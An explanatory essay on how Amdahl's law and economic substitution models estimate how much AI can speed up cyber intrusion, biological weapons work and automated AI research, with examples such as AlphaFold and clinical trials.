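# Which Steps AI Can Speed Up and Which Wait on the Physical World: Cyber Intrusion, Biological Weapons and Automated AI Research

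## Amdahl's law and the three threats it is applied to

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for working out how much faster a whole process runs when only part of it gets faster. Forecasters of AI risk use it to estimate how far AI could shorten the work behind a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a new generation of AI models. In each case, some of the work is thinking, which AI may do very quickly, but the time spent waiting for cells to grow, a network to respond or a computer to finish an experiment limits how much faster the whole process can get.

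### Where the law comes from

Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument in a short conference paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. For over a decade, some engineers had predicted that single computers were near their limits and that progress would come from connecting many processors. Amdahl disagreed. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", and that share had barely changed in ten years. A machine built for a single purpose might halve it, but Amdahl thought a cut to a third was highly improbable. Housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, with each operation waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. It would limit the machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors handled the other work.

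The paper contains no equations. What engineers now call Amdahl's law is the algebra behind that estimate, and it takes a few lines. Let the whole process take one unit of time. Some improvement (extra processors in 1967, AI here) speeds up a share *p* of that time by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*. The improved part now takes *p*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

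speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). The *fixed share* is 1 − *p*, the fraction of a process's original duration that AI does not shorten. The *ceiling* is one divided by the fixed share, the largest overall speedup possible if every other step became instantaneous. Amdahl's own numbers fit this formula. Halving the 40% leaves a fixed share of 20% and a ceiling of 5, while a ceiling of 7 requires a fixed share of about 14%, close to the cut that Amdahl thought improbable.

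If a project takes 100 days, 90 of them desk work and 10 of them waiting, *p* is 0.9. An AI system that does the desk work ten times faster cuts that work to 9 days, so the project takes 19 days and runs 5.3 times faster. A system a hundred times faster cuts the total to 10.9 days, and an infinitely fast one cuts it to 10 days, a tenfold speedup. Waiting was a tenth of the original project but is more than half of the 19-day one, so each further improvement in the AI saves less time than the last.

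How much this matters depends almost entirely on the size of the fixed share. The three processes in the table and their shares are invented and do not represent any real threat.

| Fixed share | Ceiling | Overall speedup if AI makes the rest 20 times faster | Overall speedup if AI makes the rest 200 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 10.3 | 18.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

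The same AI system makes a process ten times as fast when AI can't speed up 5% of the original work time, but only about 1.6 times as fast when it can't speed up 60%. Making the AI ten times better nearly doubles the first speedup and barely changes the second.

Forecasts of very large speedups are the most sensitive to the exact size of the fixed share, and a few days of waiting in a long project are easy to miscount. Suppose a forecaster puts the fixed share at 5% and the truth is 10%. With a 20-fold speedup elsewhere, the real gain is 6.9 times instead of 10.3, and the ceiling drops from 20 to 10. If the forecaster instead puts the share at 60% and the truth is 65%, the gain only drops from 1.6 times to 1.5.

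The formula assumes a task of fixed size whose steps run one after another. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that on larger problems the sequential part can become negligible, and large numbers of processors then work very efficiently. Simply adding up the time each step takes also doesn't work when steps overlap, or when more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The "elasticity of substitution" is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another.

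A further assumption is that the fixed share stays fixed. Amdahl expected engineers to keep clearing bottlenecks as they had so far, at least in single processors. He conceded that it is hard to foresee how they will get past a given one, since "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks". The paper that gave forecasters their argument for limits therefore also gives them a reason not to treat today's slow step as permanent.

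### The three domains

*Cyber intrusion* is unauthorised entry into computer systems to spy, steal, extort or do damage. Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and call the sequence the attack chain.

*Biological weapons development* means turning a disease-causing organism or toxin into a means of deliberately harming people. Some of it is knowledge work, and some happens in a wet lab, where people physically handle biological or chemical materials. AI developers usually group chemical weapons with biological ones.

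*Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers: coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. It can be dangerous even without an attacker, because faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers sooner and leave people less time to notice and respond.

Two of these threats are hostile acts, and the third is the ordinary business of an AI company. Forecasters treat them together largely because AI developers do so in their safety frameworks, the published documents that set out which model capabilities would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists exactly these three domains as its "Tracked Categories". To qualify, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either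 immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" opens a new kind of route and needs safeguards during development.

This grouping is a convention, and other documents group threats differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, but none for cyber operations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, groups cyber and biological risks with harmful manipulation and loss of control.

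| Domain | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No threshold |
| Biological (and chemical) weapons | Gives novices meaningful help towards known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; separately, stands in for scarce world-leading specialists |
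| Automated AI research | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research agent, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Replaces all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

These are the texts in force in early December 2026, though OpenAI's may change. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July, as the latest. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, restated the Critical cyber threshold in the same terms. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but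 gave no date.

Models have begun to reach the thresholds. OpenAI has said that its models were nearing High for biology in June 2025. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI post of 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that, in a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its automated-research threshold. Anthropic based that judgement on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

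### From capabilities to speed

Most entries in the table describe what a model can do or whom it can help. They are about *uplift*, the improvement in what a person or group achieves with AI compared with the same people without it. Only the entries for automated research include a measure of time, and Amdahl's law applies almost directly to those. OpenAI's Critical level, a fivefold pace, is impossible if steps that nobody can shorten took up more than a fifth of the 2024 timeline. Anthropic's doubling is impossible if such steps took up more than half.

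In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. The company means overall progress in AI capabilities, with one year bringing as much as two years would at the baseline rate. A footnote to the current policy says the two are kept separate because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the resulting progress. For example, if researchers' own work took up half of a project's time and AI doubled the speed of that half, the whole project would run only 1.33 times as fast.

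No such shortcut exists for cyber intrusion or biological weapons. To estimate how much sooner anything happens, a forecaster needs a *stage decomposition*, because knowing that a model can help a novice, or can find flaws in software unaided, is not enough. The forecaster breaks the activity into steps, notes which steps have to wait for which, estimates how long each takes without AI and what it waits on, and then judges how far AI shortens each one. Adding up the new durations gives the new total.

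Suppose, again with invented figures, that a 100-day project consists of 40 days of planning, 30 of writing software, 10 of review and 20 of waiting for equipment. AI makes the planning 20 times faster, the software 10 times faster and the review twice as fast, but doesn't shorten the wait. The steps now take 2, 3, 5 and 20 days, so the project takes 30 days instead of 100, and two thirds of that time is waiting. A forecast based only on the planning would have predicted a 20-fold speedup, but the project is only 3.3 times faster. The breakdown also shows where more capable AI would stop making a difference (planning, which is already down to two days) and where another kind of change, such as a second set of equipment, would make a large difference. A defender can use the same breakdown to find steps where delay is easy to add.

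The weak point is the list of steps. Analysts usually take the steps and their durations from how people did the work before AI, but someone with AI may do the work in a different order or skip a step that existed only because human experts were scarce. A step labeled "testing" may also be 90% analysis and 10% waiting, or the reverse, and the analyst's guess about the mix then determines the answer. Much of the argument over AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, is about how to put numbers on steps like these and how to combine them.

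Even a perfect decomposition would cover only part of what the frameworks address. A slow step limits how quickly one attempt can finish, but not necessarily how many people make the attempt. If a step takes ten days whatever anyone does, a thousand groups with their own equipment can all wait out the same ten days at once. The harm OpenAI associates with its High threshold for biology is an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks, which could happen without any single attempt going faster. So for each domain a forecaster has to find out which steps are slow, whether they will stay slow, and what they limit, which could be the time one attempt takes, the number of attempts, their chance of success, or the pace of a whole field.

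## What makes a step physically bottlenecked

A *physical bottleneck* is a step whose duration or capacity depends on matter, energy, equipment or transmission, so better thinking alone does not remove it. Examples are a bacterial culture that needs a night to grow and a laboratory's only electron microscope, if researchers queue for months to use it. The culture is slow because of its *latency*, which is how long one attempt takes, and starting a second culture would not shorten it. The wait for the microscope comes from limited *throughput*, the number of attempts people can complete in a given period, which a second microscope would increase.

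A group with enough equipment can run independent experiments all at once and wait only for the slowest. Extra equipment hardly helps when each experiment builds on the result of the one before, because the group has to wait for each one in turn.

Many steps are slow for reasons that are not physical, and a project schedule rarely shows the reason. "Eight weeks in the laboratory" could mean eight weeks of growth, a seven-week wait for an instrument, a safety committee that meets every other month, or a trainee who got a one-week procedure wrong seven times.

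### Four kinds of slow step

Some steps depend on natural processes that take a set amount of time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up. Animal experiments can take months, and human experiments often take years.

Other steps are slow because they wait for limited capacity, such as instruments, network bandwidth or computer chips. Money or parallel work can shorten the wait, but new capacity takes time to build. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their many theories. Greater intelligence might not help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

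A project may also have to wait on people and institutions. A reviewer can take two weeks, a regulator can take a year, and an intruder may have to wait until somebody at the target logs in. These delays aren't strictly physical, but a forecaster has to count them in the fixed share of the project's time unless AI changes how those people behave. They also vary a great deal with who is doing the work, because a criminal doesn't apply for the permits that a company has to wait for.

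Repeated failure is the cause of delay most easily mistaken for physical slowness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a procedure takes seven days and a novice gets it right one time in ten. If the attempts run one after another and the chance of success *q* stays the same, the novice needs 1/*q* attempts on average, which take 7/*q* days, or 70. Only seven of those days are unavoidable. Someone who succeeds nine times in ten needs about 8 days on average. Advice that raised the novice's *q* to a half would cut the average to 14 days, even though each attempt would still take seven.

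Advice may not be enough when a step depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science, gives the example of coaxing a cell line into growing. General-purpose models lack this sort of skill, according to the essay, but scientists have begun to write some of it down in "skills", short instruction files that tell an agent how to do a task. The essay doesn't measure how much of what is written down a beginner could carry out by hand.

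Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) sorts the obstacles differently, into five categories: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Duraisamy thinks AI mostly relieves the first two, and guesses that it could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which by Amdahl's law caps the speedup at about 1.4 times. These categories describe what a project needs. Sorting by what would shorten the wait is more useful for a forecast, because one experiment can be slow for any of the four reasons above.

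### Three tests

A step is physically bottlenecked if someone who knew everything would still have to wait for it. If they wouldn't, the step is slow because of ignorance, and AI may be able to help. "Everything" here means what people have already found out and whatever follows from it, but not the results of experiments that nobody has run. If it included those results, that person would never need an experiment, and research would have no bottlenecks. Amodei sets much the same limit, excluding things "that can't be deduced logically".

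Asking whether more equipment would shorten the wait separates delays caused by limited capacity from delays set by the process itself, though many steps involve both. If each test takes a day, testing 20 variants on one machine takes 20 days. Twenty machines could do it in one day, provided that no variant depends on the result of another. Adding more machines would not reduce the time further, because each test still takes a day.

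*Could the project reach its goal without the step?* This question is the easiest of the three to forget, and it overrides the other two. A step that nobody can speed up doesn't delay a project that skips it. The answer also depends on how one states the goal, which causes much of the disagreement.

| Kind of slow step | Would someone who knew everything still wait? | Would more equipment shorten the wait? | What else could shorten it |
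|---|---|---|---|
| Natural duration | Yes | No, but more attempts could run at once | A different method |
| Limited capacity | Yes | Yes, once someone has built it | Using the existing capacity better |
| People and institutions | Yes | Rarely | A decision by those people, or ignoring them |
| Repeated failure | Only for one successful attempt | Only by running attempts side by side | Skill, or good advice |

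The table leaves out the question about skipping, because a step of any kind can turn out to be unnecessary.

### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape affects what a protein does and which drugs can bind to it. For decades biologists had to work out these shapes by experiment, which could take months to years and cost $100,000 or more per structure, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Since the 1970s the field had produced about 130,000 structures, while databases held the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In July 2021 the company released hundreds of thousands of predictions, many close to experimental accuracy.

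A forecaster who applied the tests in 2015 would probably have wrongly concluded that finding a protein's shape required an experiment. Even the best-informed biologist seemed to have no choice but to run one, and more instruments would only have measured more proteins at once. But for many proteins, the sequences and structures already on file held enough information to work out the shape, though nobody could be sure of that until a program did it. A step can therefore stop being a bottleneck without any change in the physical world, and it is hard to know in advance which steps will.

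AlphaFold reused laboratory work that had already been done rather than removing the need for it. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind it took 100,000 PhD-years to produce. Researchers in a field without such an archive can't expect the same shortcut.

Hill and Stein found that the rate of experimental structure determination had hardly changed since AlphaFold's release, and they saw little sign of researchers moving to the proteins that it predicts badly. Structural biologists use the predictions as a first draft when they turn experimental data into a model. For proteins with no similar structure on file, the chance that researchers worked from such a draft rose by 21 percentage points, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). By 2024, more than half of the new structures of these proteins used a draft from AlphaFold. Terwilliger, Liebschner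 and colleagues had already concluded in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023) that predictions speed up experiments without replacing them.

The flat total doesn't prove that the experiments are still necessary. Hill and Stein suggest that established scientists may prefer to keep doing what they trained for, and that researchers may come to trust predictions more. Another finding seems to conflict with the flat total. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis in which researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Both findings can be true. Hill and Stein mention separate work showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the tool, so some of the 40% may reflect who the users are.

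Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in the curated database that Hill and Stein used had a measured structure. Research on the other 92% then grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on proteins with known structures, and by more than 35% by 2024. Early drug work on those proteins showed no increase, though the data are noisy. Hill and Stein's explanation is that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do in disease. AI often removed a wait of months or years for a protein's structure, but that was one of several waits in developing a new drug, and so far AI has not removed the next one.

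### Clinical trials

A clinical trial combines at least three kinds of slow step. The treatment needs time to act in the body, the organisers need to find enough patients and clinics, and regulators need to review the results. More clinics would speed up recruitment, but they would not shorten the follow-up in a trial that has to track its patients for five years to see whether they have fewer heart attacks.

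How long a clinical trial takes still depends partly on how well the drug works. Amodei argues that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. Small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance, and detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. When a treatment works very well, the trial can be smaller and the approval quicker. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been possible. Better drug design can therefore shorten a step that looks entirely physical, but can't eliminate it.

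Researchers might also be able to skip part of the trial. A drug against ageing would ordinarily take decades to test, but a reliable early sign of ageing that changes within months could stand in for the final outcome. Amodei guesses that finding such a sign is the most important thing the field needs. Researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts the later outcome, which takes long-term data.

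### Better ideas, same laboratory

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine molecular biology procedure, scientists tried them in the lab, and the model used the results to propose more. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original.

The 79-fold figure measures yield, the amount of correct product from the same amount of starting material, not speed. People still ran the experiments, and each round still took a day or two. The higher yield saves time only for a laboratory that had been repeating the procedure to collect enough product, which could now stop much sooner. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from physical results and improve a method in one harmless setup, but it provides very little evidence of how much faster a whole project would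 go.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, describes the same pattern across science. AI agents produce many ideas quickly, but testing them remains slow and expensive. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Given the same problem, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first. Penadés believed that this would have saved years, but a laboratory would still have needed some of that time to test whether the top-ranked explanation was true.

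Good ideas can reduce the number of tests needed, even when each test takes as long as before. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist chose three. In human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs showed a benefit and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the same reasoning applies as in the calculation about the novice. A higher chance of success per test shortens the search, though it still takes at least as long as one test.

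Mathematics is the main exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong still expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them. So a task with no physical wait may still be limited by how fast people work.

For the rest of science, governments and companies are investing in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. These laboratories would mostly help by running more experiments in a given time. Google DeepMind concedes that they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

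### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. Amodei proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, because planes and pilots are *complements*: a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When intelligence becomes abundant, the inputs that complement it limit how much can be done.

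Amodei lists five limiting factors. The speed of the outside world covers natural durations as well as slow hardware and communication with people. The need for data is often a matter of limited capacity, as with the accelerator. Constraints from humans include laws, habits and trial requirements. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light. The remaining factor, intrinsic complexity, doesn't fit the four kinds of slow step because it doesn't involve waiting. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more intelligent AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can today.

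Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI in the short run, but he thinks most can eventually be worked around, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He therefore forecasts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in a single year, because each experiment takes a minimum amount of time and researchers must repeat experiments a minimum number of times.

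A single project could speed up tenfold only if the steps that can't be sped up take a tenth of its original time or less, and in much of biology they seem to take more. Amodei's claim is about a whole field, however, where many projects can run side by side. It assumes that a few discoveries drive most progress and that a lack of good ideas held them back. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Someone who knew everything would have skipped that wait. But CRISPR is a hand-picked success, and Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess.

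Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasise the limits set by the outside world in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building products and spreading those products through society as separate stages, and find speed limits at each. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. Much of what organisations know is tacit, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers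 scale up these experiments quickly.

Both sides accept that the limits exist but disagree about how fast they will weaken, and neither has strong evidence on that. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on precedents such as electricity, which took decades to benefit factories, but those technologies could not help redesign the workplaces that adopted them. Amodei's forecast assumes a level of AI for which there is no precedent. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, breaks the pattern. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan still expected a human bottleneck because the work between well-defined tasks is hard to hand over.

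The positions have moved closer on clinical trials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that trials are a bottleneck for new medicines, but object that people often end the discussion there. They ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make trials faster. They also cite Amodei's forecast as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. This is a little unfair, because Amodei discusses trials at length in his essay and suggests ways to speed them up.

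Much of this argument concerns people who follow rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. An attacker therefore avoids many of the institutional delays but still faces the physical ones. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is very hard to do without. They see no equivalent for AI itself, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. A biological attack, by contrast, still depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, and they would rather governments guard those steps than restrict the models.

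## How steps combine into an overall limit

Amdahl's law adds up durations, which is correct when steps run one after another. A project might have 60 days of desk work followed by 40 days of waiting for equipment. An AI system that does the desk work 20 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 43, a speedup of 2.3. If the two parts can overlap completely, the project takes only 60 days without AI, and the same system cuts it to 40, a speedup of 1.5. The wait added nothing to the old schedule, so a forecaster could easily overlook it, but it now determines how long the project takes. If either of two steps is enough on its own, the project needs only the quicker one.

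Forecasts about research groups, companies or whole economies are usually about output per year, not how long one project takes. Organisations can move money and people between projects, and can often make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of substitution, and Amdahl's law is a special case of it.

### The CES function

A *production function* is a formula that gives output from inputs. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, is a common choice when inputs can partly replace each other. With two inputs, *K* and *L*, it is

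*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average in which *K* has weight α, and then undoes the power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research, with *K* as computing power, *L* as the thinking that AI researchers do and *Y* as the pace of progress. The exponent ρ determines how well extra *L* makes up for a shortage of *K*. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead.

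The table shows how output changes when *K* stays fixed and *L* grows. The inputs have equal weights and both start at 1, so output also starts at 1.

| Case | ρ | σ | Output if *L* grows 100-fold | Limit if *L* grows forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | Infinite | 50.5 | None |
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | 30 | None |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 10 | None |
| Complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
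| Complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Strict complements | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With perfect substitutes, output depends only on the inputs' total. Strict complements, such as planes and pilots when each plane needs one pilot, are the opposite extreme. Output then equals the scarcer input, a relationship economists call a Leontief function. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α). In that case output has no limit as *L* grows, but with equal weights a tenfold gain in output takes a hundredfold increase in *L*. The formula can also be used for inputs other than labour and capital. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies it to a single job with two tasks, where the inputs are a worker's skill at each.

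A limit exists only when ρ is below zero, and it is very sensitive to ρ. In the table's example, it is 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Such cases are hard to distinguish using ordinary data. If *L* doubles, output rises by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by 38% at ρ = −0.4, yet output has no limit in the first case and a limit of 5.7 in the second. Forethought raises this objection to forecasts that use values of ρ estimated in other industries. Many of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while a forecast of runaway AI progress requires extrapolating by several orders of magnitude.

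Amdahl's law is the CES formula with ρ = −1 and each step weighted by its share of the original time. The overall speed is then the weighted harmonic mean of the steps' speeds, which is one divided by the sum of each step's share over its speed. If half the time is fixed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed to 2 times the original, as in the table.

The right value of ρ also depends on whether the formula is applied to a single firm or a whole economy. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms whose inputs are strict complements. Under some further assumptions, their combined output follows a CES function with an elasticity between zero and one. An economy can therefore substitute between inputs more easily than any firm in it, and an estimate for the economy may overstate how easily one laboratory can do so.

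### How much unlimited machines would speed up research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) uses this mathematics to work out how much AI could accelerate a field of research. He divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, meaning any research equipment from microscopes and centrifuges to AI, can do some. A team with a fixed budget takes wages and machine costs as given and splits its money between the tasks to make the fastest progress.

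The results depend on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter, θ. θ is the same exponent as ρ above, applied to many tasks instead of two inputs. Jones assumes θ is negative, which makes the tasks complements.

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, so Jones often takes machine tasks to be the remaining third. If machines became infinitely productive at those tasks while people did everything else as before, progress would be 2.25 times as fast with θ = −1. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to only 1.5 times for the same third.

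The difference comes from the budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million a year on people and $30 million on machine tasks. Once the machine tasks take no time, the laboratory gets Amdahl's factor of 1.5. Those tasks also no longer cost anything, so it can use the $30 million to hire 50% more people, which makes the slow tasks go 1.5 times as fast. The two gains multiply to give a total speedup of 2.25.

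The laboratory gets this second gain only if money speeds up the slow tasks, as it does when the laboratory is short of programmers or has a queue for an instrument. If the slow task is a chain of cell cultures, each depending on the last, the gain falls back towards 1.5. Hiring is also easier for one laboratory than for a whole field, which would have to train people or bid up their wages.

Even the 2.25 figure overstates AI's effect, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that software can't replace. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, progress becomes at most 1.44 times as fast, even with unlimited productivity on that half. The laboratory would progress just as fast if all its machine tasks became only four times as productive.

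Much larger gains become possible when AI also takes over work that people do now. Let *u* be the share of the original spending that went on tasks AI does not improve. When AI is infinitely productive at everything else, Jones's formulas reduce to

limit = (1/*u*)^(1 − 1/θ)

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks as well as all the machine tasks, *u* is three quarters of two thirds, or a half. With θ = −1 the exponent is 2, so the limit is 4. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, *u* is one fifteenth and the limit is 225. The table's middle column gives Jones's four results, and the columns on either side show the same formula's results for stronger and weaker bottlenecks.

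| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Spending left unimproved | Strict complements (θ → −∞) | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

If tasks are strict complements, the limit is exactly one divided by the unimproved share, as in Amdahl's law. Each additional unit of progress then requires a fixed amount of every task, so the costs add up as durations do. If one task can substitute for another at all, the limit is higher than Amdahl's.

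The limit of 225 requires infinite machine productivity, so it is not a forecast. If machines did half of the tasks at the start and became 100 times as productive, the same model gives about 59. The 225 also assumes that every existing machine task improves, including those done by telescopes and particle accelerators. If half of the spending on those tasks stays unimproved, as in the 1.44 case, *u* rises from one fifteenth to nearly a quarter and the limit drops from 225 to about 18. So a physical bottleneck that hardly mattered when people did most of the work becomes the main constraint once machines do most of it.

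Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at a few of them. At θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80% about ten times. But taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself, because if machines started with half the tasks and took over all the rest without getting better on average, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

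### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones's best evidence for θ comes from a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated that θ was negative in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. These estimates rely on differences between people on research teams, not between machines. They support the idea that a weak contributor holds a team back more than a strong one lifts it, but they don't show whether this also applies to very capable AI.

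Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast. This rules out perfect substitutes, but it doesn't show that θ is as low as −1. Such an example is informative only if the task was a large part of the work. If the calculation had a weight of 1% in the research and became a million times faster, progress would rise by only about 15% even under Cobb-Douglas, where no limit exists.

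Forethought gives three reasons why the limit may be looser. Estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever has become plentiful. Data on hiring more workers can't show what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. And CES with a negative exponent is a "weakest link" formula, whereas a goal with several possible routes depends on the best one. These are good reasons to distrust a precise limit, but none establishes that an easier route exists in a given field. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) obtained estimates that point in opposite directions depending on the specification.

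All of Jones's figures describe the initial jump in the pace of progress. If discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, some of the gain fades. Progress across a whole economy also depends on many fields, and slow fields can hold back the total just as slow tasks hold back a field. Still, even a modest acceleration would matter a great deal. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would bring living standards to about 50 times their starting level after 150 years.

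### More work in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes that people use a faster process to finish the same job sooner. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that computer users almost never do this. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8% of the work was serial, meaning the processors couldn't share it. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for that range, but the group achieved 1,016 to 1,021.

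They had run a much larger simulation rather than the same one faster, because people with a more powerful machine usually choose a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before. Loading the program and other serial work did not grow with the problem, so it became a smaller share of the total. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant. If *s′* is the serial share of the running time on the new machine and the rest runs *N* times as fast as it would on one processor, the machine does *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*N* times as much work as one processor would in the same time.

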